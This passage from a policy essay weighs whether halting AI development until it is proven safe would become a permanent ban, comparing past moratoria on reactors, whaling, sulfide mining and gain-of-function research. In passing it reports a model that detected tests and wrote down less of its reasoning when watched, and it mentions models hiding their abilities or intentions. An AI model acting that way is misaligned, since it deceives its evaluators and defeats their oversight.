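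The waste condition for ending California's nuclear ban is still unmet after 50 years. Insurance Journal's *California Is Reconsidering Nuclear Energy After 50-Year Ban* (2026) describes a bill, introduced in February, that would let the state approve reactor designs licensed by the federal government since 2005. The Independent Institute's *Ensuring Power Reliability in California* (2026) argues for repealing the ban entirely. Both proposals would allow new reactors without requiring that the waste condition be met.

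Repeal might change little at first. Ralph Cavanagh, who helped negotiate an agreement to close California's last nuclear plant, told Insurance Journal that no utility in the state had shown "the slightest interest" in building more reactors. He opposes new reactors, but the high costs at Vogtle in Georgia support his point. The moratorium may have been the main obstacle to new reactors for only part of its half century in force.

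### Commercial whaling

The International Whaling Commission (IWC), a body of member governments, limits how many whales each country may kill. By 1982, whalers had driven several species close to extinction, and the governments could not agree on safe limits. According to the IWC's *The 'moratorium'*, scientists lacked some of the information they needed, and governments disagreed about whether whaling was acceptable at all.

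The International Whaling Commission voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits to zero from 1986. Under its *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention*, the commission was to keep the decision under review using "the best scientific advice". By 1990 at the latest, it was to assess the effect on whale stocks and consider other catch limits.

The review was due by 1990, but the ban did not expire then. John MacGregor, a British minister, told Parliament that the zero limits were "of indefinite duration", according to Hansard's *International Whaling Conference*. Changing them requires three-quarters of the votes cast for or against, so if 32 countries vote, as in 1982, nine can keep the ban in force. If the ban had been set to expire in 1990 unless renewed, nine countries could have ended it by voting against renewal.

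Scientists did most of what the text required. They developed a procedure that calculates a safe catch from estimates of how many whales exist and records of past catches, and tested it in computer simulations with bad data. The less certain the estimates are, the smaller the catch it allows. It sets the catch to zero if a stock is below 54 percent of its original size.

The International Whaling Commission accepted the procedure but did not use it to allow whaling. In 1992, 16 of the 28 countries at a meeting in Glasgow voted to develop a monitoring scheme first. Eleven abstained, and only Norway voted against, because it wanted to end the moratorium at once, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992). The chairman of the scientific committee resigned the following year over how governments had treated the committee's work. At the end of the decade, the commission still said it would not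 consider catch limits above zero until it had a system of inspectors and observers.

Governments had a good reason to want inspectors, since Soviet fleets had secretly killed more than 100,000 whales. But some governments had also come to oppose commercial whaling on principle, and better estimates of whale numbers could not change their minds. In 2018, a majority of the commission declared commercial whaling no longer necessary.

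The whaling ban never bound every country that wanted to hunt. The International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule to the International Convention* (1985) records that Japan asked for a footnote stating that the zero catch limits did not bind governments with standing objections to them. Norway used its objection to resume commercial whaling in 1993. Japan withdrew its objection, continued to hunt under an exception for research, and left the commission in 2019 to hunt commercially. For most members, the zero limits have been in force for 40 years.

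### Wisconsin's mines

Wisconsin has deposits of copper, zinc and gold mixed with sulfide minerals. When mining exposes the sulfides to air and water, they can produce acid that pollutes rivers for centuries. In 1998, the state adopted a law that environmentalists called "Prove It First". The bill passed the state senate 29 to 3 and the assembly 91 to 6, according to the Sierra Club's *Blocking Destructive Mining*.

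The Wisconsin Legislature's *1997 Wisconsin Act 171* (1998) barred the state from issuing a mining permit until an applicant had supplied evidence from mining in comparable acid-producing rock in the United States or Canada. The evidence had to show that such a mine had operated for at least ten years, and that such a mine had been closed for at least ten years, in both cases without polluting water. The Department of Natural Resources had to verify the evidence.

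This condition is more precise than anything in the AI proposals, and the applicant clearly bore the burden of proof. A company could meet both requirements with a single mine after 20 years, or it could cite two mines. According to the Wisconsin Department of Natural Resources' *1997 Act 171*, officials refused to require that a site's geology be similar to Wisconsin's because legislators had repeatedly rejected amendments that would have required it.

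A company that wanted to mine near Crandon, in northern Wisconsin, proposed three examples in 1999: a gold mine in California, a closed gold mine in northern Canada and a closed copper mine in Arizona. The Arizona mine was supposed to meet both requirements. In 2002, officials told the company that the Arizona mine did not qualify. They had no reason to think it had polluted the water, but they had "simply not enough information" about the years since it closed. Officials never reached a final decision on the other two, because local Native American tribes bought the Crandon site in 2003 and withdrew the application.

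The law also counted pollution only if a court or other legal proceeding had established a violation, though a settlement with a fine was enough, even if the company admitted nothing. The state's own Flambeau mine shows how this definition could work. Supporters of mining cited it as a clean closed mine, although monitoring continued to find elevated copper there, according to LexBlog. The mine had operated only from about 1993 to 1997, too briefly to meet the law's ten-year operating requirement.

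Environmentalists replied that a federal judge had found eleven violations of the Clean Water Act, according to the Wisconsin Institute for Law & Liberty (2021), which favoured repeal. An appeals court reversed that judgment in 2013 because the company had reasonably relied on its state permit. A court ruling could therefore change the mine's official record under the 1998 law even if the water stayed the same.

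Wisconsin regulators never finally determined that any applicant had met the moratorium's condition, and critics called the law a de facto ban, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Gov. Walker Signs Bill Lifting Mining Moratorium* (2017). Governor Scott Walker, who had voted for the moratorium as a legislator, signed its repeal in December 2017, arguing that technology had improved. The repeal had passed the Senate 19 to 14 and the Assembly 53 to 38, according to Infosuperior's *Wisconsin Sulfide Mining Ban Eliminated*.

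Since the repeal took effect in July 2018, applicants have no longer had to point to a clean mine elsewhere. Instead, officials must find that the proposed technology can meet environmental standards, which is a prediction rather than a record of past performance. According to the Wisconsin Legislative Council's *2017 Wisconsin Act 134*, the operator must also guarantee money for expected repairs up to 250 years after the waste site closes.

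No sulfide mine has opened since. In July 2026, a Canadian company was drilling to explore one deposit but was probably years from applying for a mining permit, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Mining Project in National Forest in Wisconsin Could Get Fast-Tracked Federal Permit* (2026). As in California, the moratorium may not have been the only thing stopping the industry.

### What separates the halts that ended

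The table gives the 2014 and 2025 halts on gain-of-function research separate rows because they had different results.

| Halt | Who could meet the condition | Who judged | Dates set in advance | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Researchers | Mostly researchers, then the NIH | Meeting in early 1975 | About 7 months | Lifted with precautions; hazards still poorly known |
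| Gain-of-function, 2014 | Federal officials | Federal officials | Target of under a year | 38 months | Lifted; condition met |
| Gain-of-function, 2025 | Federal officials | Federal officials | New policy due in 120 days | Over a year | Policy adopted; some research now banned |
| California reactors, 1976 | Federal government | State commission | None | 50 years so far | In force; condition unmet |
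| Commercial whaling, 1982 decision | Scientists, for the assessment | Three-quarters of voting governments | Review by 1990 | 40 years so far | In force; scientists' procedure unused |
| Wisconsin mines, 1998 | Companies, using mines elsewhere | State officials | None | 20 years | Repealed; never finally found met |

Biologists could do much to end their own 1974 halt by designing containment and weakening bacteria in their laboratories, while a Californian utility could only wait for Congress. But being able to supply evidence did not restart commercial whaling, even after scientists had produced a method for setting catches.

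Every halt left some related work legal, so permitted work alone can't explain why some halts ended and others didn't. Virologists could study natural viruses, for example, and Californian utilities could run the exempted reactors. Permitted work helps end a halt when it produces the missing evidence, as experiments on containment did in the 1970s, but running a reactor at Diablo Canyon doesn't create a place for its waste.

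Setting dates also had mixed effects. The Asilomar meeting was held on time, the 2014 review took much longer than planned, and the whaling review did not lead to the ban being lifted. A date can force people to meet, but they can still leave the halt in place unless it ends automatically.

The clearest difference is whether the people who judged the condition wanted to lift the moratorium. The scientists at Asilomar wanted to return to their experiments, and the agencies that reviewed gain-of-function research in 2014 also funded it. Most governments in the IWC, by contrast, had no whaling industry to protect. A change in who held power also explains the different gain-of-function policies of 2017 and 2026, and Wisconsin legislators repealed the mining law when a majority more sympathetic to mining was in office. Even in California, where the Energy Commission has to wait for the federal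 government, the legislature could change the law at any time if it wanted new reactors.

A judge who wants a moratorium to end may decide too early that its safety condition has been met. The Asilomar scientists resumed most work before they had measured the hazards, and it went well. That is good evidence that recombinant bacteria were less dangerous than feared, but it doesn't show that the scientists would have recognised a real danger.

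The five cases can't establish what causes a halt to end. They are well-known examples, not a random sample, and a halt that ended quietly after a few weeks may have left few records. With so few cases, a pattern can also easily arise by chance. If two of five halts ended, and a feature appeared in exactly two of the five at random, there would be a one in ten chance that they were the same two. Someone who checked four independent features of this kind would have a 34 percent chance of finding at least one perfect match. The four features here also overlap, because people who can meet a condition themselves often help to judge it.

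None of these halts bound rival great powers that were investing heavily in the activity. The recombinant DNA industry barely existed in 1974, and Genentech, one of its first companies, was founded two years later. Even then, the moratorium could only be called "universally observed" in laboratories that other scientists knew about. At about that time, the Soviet Union was setting up a secret weapons programme that later used genetic engineering to make germs resistant to antibiotics. The IWC had international membership, but whaling was a small industry, and the countries that most wanted to hunt found legal ways to continue. The AI companies' pauses of 2026 involved far more money but lasted only weeks.

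A worldwide halt would also rule out evidence from places without a halt, which Wisconsin's law relied on. Wisconsin could ask for an example of a clean mine because mining continued in Arizona, California and Canada. If every country had adopted the same law in 1998, companies could have cited only mines that already existed, and no new mine using better technology could have built up a ten-year record. PauseAI's treaty would leave existing AI models available for study, but no country could train a more powerful one to test whether new safety methods worked on it.

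## Whether the demand amounts to a permanent ban

Critics often say that a halt lasting until someone proves AI safe would never end. A ban can be permanent by intention, if the people proposing it want it to last forever, as Sanders and Casar do with their ban on superintelligence. It can be permanent by logic, if nobody could ever meet the condition for lifting it. Or it can be permanent in practice, if people could meet the condition but the ban stays anyway, as the zero limits on whaling have. A legislature might repeal an intentionally permanent ban after two years, while a pause that everyone expected to be short might last for generations.

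In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, the researcher Matthew Barnett (2023) estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that society would impose legal restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years and have no predictable end date. By advanced AI he meant systems that can cheaply do nearly all intellectual work. His estimate includes halts that eventually end, such as one lifted after 15 years, as well as permanent bans. He thought governments could cause such a delay by banning the technology outright, repeatedly extending a temporary pause, or regulating so strictly that nobody could build it.

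Barnett and other critics rely on five premises, although few of them use all five:

1. Nobody can show that a system is safe if nobody may build it.
2. The demand names no standard of proof, so opponents of AI can always ask for more.
3. Officials get the blame for disasters but not for benefits that people never receive, so they will never approve anything.
4. A halt creates interests and habits that keep it going.
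5. Safety research needs frontier models, so a halt stops the work that would end it.

A critic can argue that the ban is permanent without showing that every premise is true. If nobody can show that a system is safe without building it, the ban is necessarily permanent, even if officials are brave enough to lift it and nobody profits from the halt. The premise about the missing standard is weaker on its own, because people who can raise a standard don't always do so.

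Critics and campaigners also disagree about what the proposal is. *Deconfusing Pauses* distinguishes a moratorium, which aims to prevent human-level AI for a long time, from a slowdown that gives researchers and governments time to prepare. In *Pause For Thought*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander observed that participants in a 2023 debate couldn't agree on what "pause" meant. One participant told Barnett that hardly anyone in the debate wanted the kind of pause in FLI's letter. Barnett replied that tens of thousands of people had signed the letter and that he was taking their words at face value.

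### A machine that nobody may build

Barnett saw no way to prove a new AI system safe in a strict sense. He doubted that developers could meet such a standard in decades, "or perhaps even centuries". Dean Ball criticized the Statement on Superintelligence out of a similar doubt, complaining that research could hardly proceed under an "until proven safe" rule.

Barnett's main reason was that an AI might hide its intentions even under close examination. This is a good reason to distrust tests, but the problem remains after the system is built. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, reports that GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. Even with access to the model, the testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether it was safe. A halt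 would therefore deprive them of less evidence than the premise suggests.

Defenders reply that people can learn about a system before it exists from theory, current models and smaller systems. Engineers can show that a bridge will stand before anyone builds it, because they know how steel behaves and have tested pieces of it. AI researchers have no comparable theory, but they have plenty of systems to test. Rodriguez points out that researchers could keep studying today's models if companies stopped building stronger ones.

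A participant in the discussion of Barnett's essay compared the halt to a ban on nuclear weapons tests that lets laboratories learn enough to build better power stations. Under such a halt, experts would allow particular kinds of AI in particular situations as they came to understand them, without requiring proof about superintelligence in general.

Whether this reply works depends on how a law defines the halt. The Sanders-Casar bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one "precursor" trait, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026). One of these traits is the ability to automate AI research, which the sponsors say today's models already have. On that reading, researchers couldn't lawfully keep the models they were supposed to study.

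A halt defined by a limit on computation leaves more room for research. Barnett cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in computer vision halved about every nine months. If language models followed the same trend, then after three years a permitted training run could achieve what would once have taken 16 times as much computation. Researchers would get new evidence from such runs, but permitted models would also become more capable during the halt. PauseAI's proposal partly prevents this with a separate limit on expected capabilities.

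If proof means a literal guarantee, the premise is close to true, because even a finished model can't be tested in every situation. The premise is much weaker if a lower standard is enough, and some defenders of a halt would accept a very low one. A reader of Barnett's essay thought a pause of several decades would be worthwhile if it gave even a 20 percent chance of being 80 percent sure that AI was safe. At those odds, most such pauses would fail, and a successful one would still leave a risk of up to 20 percent, far above the 1 percent limit in the earlier example.

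### A standard that can always rise

Without a written standard for ending the halt, a developer can never say that it has done enough, though each request for more evidence may be reasonable. Suppose the developer runs a thousand tests without a failure and its opponents ask for ten thousand. The developer runs those too, and its opponents then ask for a kind of test that nobody has invented yet.

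New proposals still have this fault. In November 2026, Greg Casar suggested a shorter bill against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly design better AI systems. According to Reason, he told a podcast that it might attract Republican support. He wanted the restriction to last "until we have better control". That standard is easier to meet than "guaranteed", since almost any improvement might count as better, but people could argue just as much over whether it had been met.

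One reply is that legislators can write a standard down, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) gives an example in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Marcus told the US Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency, and he thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years. But he opposes a permanent, unilateral ban on research into superhuman AI because he expects it to leave the United States behind. His word "unilateral" is only partly fair, because the bill would also direct the government to seek international agreements, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

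Marcus recommends a text by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of FLI. Under it, companies could continue with narrow tools and with systems well below the frontier. They could develop systems that combine more intelligence, generality and autonomy only if they "demonstrate with high assurance to a capable independent authority" that there is enough alignment, control and oversight. Marcus likes this because it gives companies an incentive to meet the standard, whereas only Congress could lift the ban in the bill.

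Aguirre answers two of the questions that FLI and PauseAI left open by requiring developers to supply the evidence and an independent authority to judge it. Aguirre doesn't specify how high "high assurance" is, so one authority might accept 95 percent and another might insist on 99.9999 percent. A number such as Barten's 0.002 percent a year would settle that, if anyone could measure the risk.

Scott Alexander suggests agreeing in advance on the standard for ending a halt. In his imaginary debate on Astral Codex Ten, *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, the supporter of a pause wants the United States and China to set a red line that would start it and "green lines" for the control methods they would need to see before winding it down. Governments can bargain over these lines more fairly before a halt begins, because they don't yet know whose models a particular test would keep off the market.

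A standard written today may turn out to be useless. The leading models have already passed PauseAI's multiple-choice threshold, and models might learn to recognise whatever tests a treaty names. Someone therefore needs the power to revise the standard, but they could also use that power to keep raising it. The law could limit this by requiring the regulator to judge each application under the rules in force when the developer filed it. But the regulator would need an emergency exception in case testers later found a new danger, and opponents of frontier AI would have a reason to use it often.

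### Officials who never say yes

Fear of blame can make AI regulators too cautious, as it can with drug regulators, but that isn't enough to conclude that officials will never approve anything.

Suppose an official loses D in reputation by approving a system that proves dangerous, and loses W by refusing one that would have been safe. If p is the probability that the system is dangerous, approving is better for the official when pD is smaller than (1 − p)W, which means

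p < W/(D + W).

If D is 9,999 times as large as W, the official approves only when the risk is below 0.01 percent, a hundredth of the 1 percent limit in the earlier example. If research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, as in one case of the waiting-time model, reaching 0.01 percent takes over 40 years longer than reaching 1 percent. An overly cautious official could therefore prolong the halt by decades. But this caution rules out approval forever only if W is zero, meaning that refusing has no downside.

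W is unlikely to be zero for AI, because many people have an interest in pointing out what would be lost in a halt. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, called banning advances in AI a "profound mistake". ITIF's *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation* (2026) listed likely losses including medical breakthroughs, higher productivity and lower costs for families. Later that month, the guests on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* discussed the cancer cures that would be lost to an 18-month pause. An American official who refused a safe system would also have to answer to a president who wants superintelligence and to anyone who fears that China will build it first.

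Regulators in other fields do grant approval. The FDA approves new medicines every year, and federal officials lifted the 2014 pause on gain-of-function research. Fear of blame also gives officials little reason to guard against extinction, since nobody would survive to blame them. Officials worried about their careers probably fear smaller disasters more, such as a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals, so they may demand the most evidence about risks that campaigners consider secondary.

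### Interests and habits

Barnett feared that other people might take over a pause for their own reasons, such as protecting jobs or keeping things as they are. His main example is Germany, whose government announced a three-month halt to some of its nuclear reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and then decided to close them all. The example is weaker than it looks, because most of the opposition to nuclear power predated the halt. A 2002 law had already set out a plan to phase out nuclear power, and the government had postponed the closures only months before the accident.

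He also cites the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests as one that later became law. But it collapsed in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing and the United States soon followed. Two years later they signed a treaty that made part of the moratorium permanent by banning tests in the atmosphere.

Barnett has a better argument for why a long halt might be hard to end. Chips would keep getting cheaper and researchers might keep improving algorithms, so when the halt ended, developers could suddenly train much more capable systems. AI researchers call this unused potential a compute overhang. The price of computation has historically halved every two to three years, so after ten years the same budget would buy about 16 times as much. If algorithms also improved at the computer-vision rate, developers could reach the old level of performance with about a ten-thousandth of the computation. Together,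 the two trends would make a training run on the same budget more than 100,000 times as effective.

A halt would probably slow both trends, but a longer halt would still lead to a larger jump when it ends, giving people more reason to extend it. A government could avoid the jump by raising the limit tenfold each year, which would use up the overhang in five or six years.

Some defenders of a pause share the concern about incentives. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* was written by an advocate of pausing who became warier of the idea after talking with a contributor to the research group Anima Labs in the summer of 2026. Alexander's imaginary supporter concedes that a gradual approach could become more extreme, though he thinks there are ways to make that less likely.

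Unlike the whaling ban, a halt on AI would be opposed by the strongest interests. AI companies and their investors have committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing, and during a halt they could use only part of that computing to run existing models.

Barnett gives another reason to expect a halt to break down. Any country that left the agreement might become enormously rich, and training would keep getting cheaper. If an international ban on chip making raised the price of chips by 1,000 percent, to 11 times the old price, hardware improvements at the historical rate would bring it back down in about nine years. If algorithms improved too, the cost of training to the same level would return to what it was before the ban in only about two years. Barnett concludes that a halt of more than a few decades would probably require a worldwide police state.

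One reader replied that people and governments would almost certainly prefer ending the pause to living under totalitarianism, in which case the pause wouldn't be permanent. Barnett answered that totalitarian government isn't rare, since many people already live under autocracies. Still, the claim that nobody could end a halt and the claim that nobody could sustain one weaken each other. Both can be true if law-abiding countries stay halted out of habit while others secretly continue, which may be the worst outcome for safety.

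### Research during a halt

The dispute about safety research matters most to people who want advanced AI eventually. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel has asked, "Pause to do what?" Nora Belrose, who studied the inner workings of neural networks at the research group EleutherAI, expected alignment research to enter a "winter" during a pause. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), she argued that researchers would still do some good work, but plausible mistakes would come to be accepted because there would be no experiments to refute them. She thought this had happened before, for example with the idea that AI systems will rigidly maximise a single goal, which she believes theorists adopted without good evidence.

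Several of the earlier discoveries support her. Nobody could have watched about 700 AI agents join an attack on another company until agents were able to do it. OpenAI's staff discovered some failures only by using a new model. A laboratory restricted to older models might have spent years preparing for the wrong problems.

But researchers still have much to learn from the models they already have. The 2026 proof about closing quotation marks, for example, only reached the scale of a 2019 model. A halt would give researchers time to catch up with models already in use.

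Researchers disagree about whether stronger AI would help with safety research. In *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, Michael Dickens (2026) writes that some people would wait to pause until AI reaches human level, partly because it could then do safety research. Dickens wants to pause as soon as possible and thinks it would be harder to stop later. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #194* in November that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. This is only one result about one model, but critics of a halt could conclude from it that researchers need a better model, and defenders could conclude that the promised help hasn't arrived.

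On Patel's podcast, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave another reason for stopping early, which Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) summarised in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Christiano thought that if a company built a very powerful system and then held it back for safety reasons, there was a good chance someone would steal or leak it. He would pause progress on frontier algorithms until both security and alignment are ready. The security condition partly answers Patel's question, because a company can improve its security without training a stronger model.

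Even if safety research is slower during a halt, it might achieve more before a dangerous system is built. Suppose researchers need to complete 50 units of safety work. With frontier models they complete 10 units a year, but the dangerous system is built after two years, when they have finished only 20. During a halt they complete 5 units a year and reach 50 after ten years, before the system is built.

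If some of the work is impossible without frontier models, however, the halt never ends. For example, if researchers can complete only 30 of the 50 units using existing models, they stop making progress after six years. The premise therefore assumes a limit on what people can learn from existing systems, which is a much stronger claim than that research would slow down. Belrose's "winter" comes close to this claim. Barnett takes a milder position, counting extra research time as a benefit of a pause but expecting each additional year to bring less. The evidence so far shows that frontier models reveal new problems, but it doesn't establish whether people could solve the existing problems without those models.

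### Three different answers

Many defenders say the halt is temporary because people can solve the problem. Christiano's condition implies this, and so does the plan of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. According to Lawfare, he wants to delay superintelligence so that the harm from highly capable AI doesn't outweigh the benefits. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) also plans for an end, although the researchers who drafted its agreement think the wait could last decades. In 2023, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called for a moratorium that was "indefinite and worldwide". An indefinite moratorium could still end, but a critic would have little reason to expect that soon.

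Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, also belongs in this group. In Shapira's *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom "Enablers" Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, a 2026 interview, the host described her organisation's aim as a treaty that pauses frontier development "until it's safe to proceed". In 2023, a participant in the pause debate who was careful not to speak for her gave a different account, in which Elmore mainly wanted to shift the burden of proof and the most dangerous training would stop until companies accepted that they must prove their models safe before release. Such a halt could end within months, because companies can accept a duty much sooner than they can fulfil it, and OpenAI proposed something similar in November 2026.

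Calling a halt temporary does not ensure that it will end. When a defender of the pause described it as a stop-gap until stronger international rules arrived, Belrose objected that the label would not bring those rules about. She thought a global pause was highly unlikely, and she also opposed one.

The second kind of defender accepts that the halt may never end. PauseAI says people should never train such systems if nobody can solve alignment. This follows from the campaigners' premises, though critics sometimes quote it as an embarrassing admission. If a medicine would always kill its patients, it would be right to ban it permanently. The possibility of a permanent halt counts against PauseAI's position only if superintelligence might be safe or its benefits would justify the danger.

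Much of the disagreement is about the size of that danger. Barnett thought most advanced AI systems might be more ethical than most people, and preferred a presumption in favour of innovation. Ball's *2023*, an essay on his own views, is subtitled "Why I am Not a Doomer". A reader of Belrose's essay replied that most technologies have essentially no chance of causing a catastrophe, so someone who thinks AI poses a significant risk can't treat it like the others. A permanent ban will seem an absurd waste to someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent, but may seem the sensible default to someone who puts it at 50 percent.

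Other defenders answer that the public could decide to resume without full proof. They expect a global halt to end when people agree either that AI is safe or that the risk is worth taking. A future generation suffering from a pandemic might choose to take a 2 percent risk, and no law passed today could stop it from repealing the halt.

If voters could end the halt by accepting the remaining risk, its permanence would be a political choice rather than a logical necessity, but the campaigners' texts don't provide for this. The Statement on Superintelligence requires public buy-in as well as scientific consensus, so the public could block a project that scientists consider safe but couldn't approve one they consider risky. PauseAI allows training only if safety can be guaranteed. A campaigner can consistently say that the halt will end if people solve alignment and never end if they can't.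 Adding that voters may accept the risk anyway would mean giving up the demand for a guarantee.

### Intention, logic or practice

None of the five premises shows that campaigners intend a permanent ban, so critics have to find evidence of that intent in what campaigners write and say. The clearest case is the Sanders-Casar ban on superintelligence, but one supporter, Google DeepMind software engineer Swante Scholz, seemed to have a shorter period in mind. He told the Associated Press that a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future", the Los Angeles Times reported. PauseAI intends a permanent ban only if alignment proves unsolvable.

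The demand could logically amount to a permanent ban in two cases. If the standard is a literal guarantee, it may be impossible to meet for a system that has not been built. If safety research depends on frontier models and existing ones teach researchers too little, the halt would block the research needed to end it. Read literally, PauseAI's rule for training above its stricter threshold is therefore probably a permanent ban as a matter of logic. The Statement on Superintelligence is not, because it requires a scientific consensus, which scientists can reach without a guarantee.

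The other three premises concern whether a halt would be permanent in practice, and they are the hardest to assess. A missing standard, cautious officials and vested interests can prolong a halt for decades, as the nuclear and whaling cases show. They don't make it last forever, because a new majority can repeal it or a rival can ignore it. Barnett's estimate of more than ten years with no fixed end is a reasonable description of this danger, but calling it a "permanent ban" overstates it.

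Campaigners could answer some of these objections by rewriting the demand, but each change would give up some safety.

| Objection | Kind of permanence | Possible change | Cost to safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can test a system that nobody may build | By logic | Staged permission | Each stage carries some risk |
| No standard is named | In practice | Numerical threshold | The number may be wrong or badly measured |
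| Officials never say yes | In practice | Review date with written reasons | More chances to approve a dangerous system |
| Interests and habits sustain the halt | In practice | Sunset clause | Training may resume with safety unshown |
| Research needs frontier models | By logic, if existing models teach too little | Staged permission in secure facilities | A stronger model may escape or leak |

A numerical threshold can limit either risk or the amount of computation used in a training run. A risk limit addresses what people care about, but the error in calculating the risk can be larger than the limit. A computation limit is easier to check but goes out of date as algorithms improve. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, argued on ChinaTalk that nobody can measure the frontier. If he is right, officials would still have to use their judgment even with a written threshold.

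With staged permission, a developer trains a slightly larger model, outside experts study it, and the regulator decides on the next step. If each stage doubles the computation, a developer needs seven stages to increase it a hundredfold. At a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe per stage, the total risk is about 0.7 percent. At 1 percent per stage, it is about 6.8 percent, well above the limit in the earlier example. To accept this approach, PauseAI would have to replace "guaranteed" with an acceptable risk for each stage. A model that hid its abilities would make the early stages look safer than they were.

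Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, a former communications officer at the UK AI Security Institute, favours similar flexibility. One chapter of her interview in Shapira's *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?* (2026) is titled "Build the Speed Dial, Not the Pause Button". Barnett proposes mandatory liability insurance and licences to deploy powerful systems as alternatives to a pause. A deployment licence would avoid most of the danger of a permanent ban but would not cover training or internal testing.

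A review date is less risky than an expiry date because the halt continues unless somebody acts, though each review is another chance for a mistaken approval. Officials have to explain regularly why they are refusing approval, and a court or newspaper can compare this year's reasons with last year's. The whaling review shows that this may achieve little when most reviewers oppose the activity.

A sunset clause is the most complete answer to the fear that a halt will outlast its reasons, but it is also the most dangerous change, because it returns the burden of proof to those who want to continue the halt. Suppose a legislature must renew the halt every two years, and each vote has an independent 80 percent chance of passing. The halt then has a 33 percent chance of surviving five votes and an 11 percent chance of surviving ten. If safety research needs 20 years, training will very likely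 resume too early, and companies can wait for a legislature that favours them.

Legislators could reduce that danger by having a licensing system, like those for drugs and nuclear reactors, replace the halt when it expires. Developers would still have to show a regulator that a particular model is safe enough before they train it. Critics would get a definite end to the general halt. Campaigners would keep the burden of proof on developers but lose the rule that nobody may proceed without a guarantee of safety.
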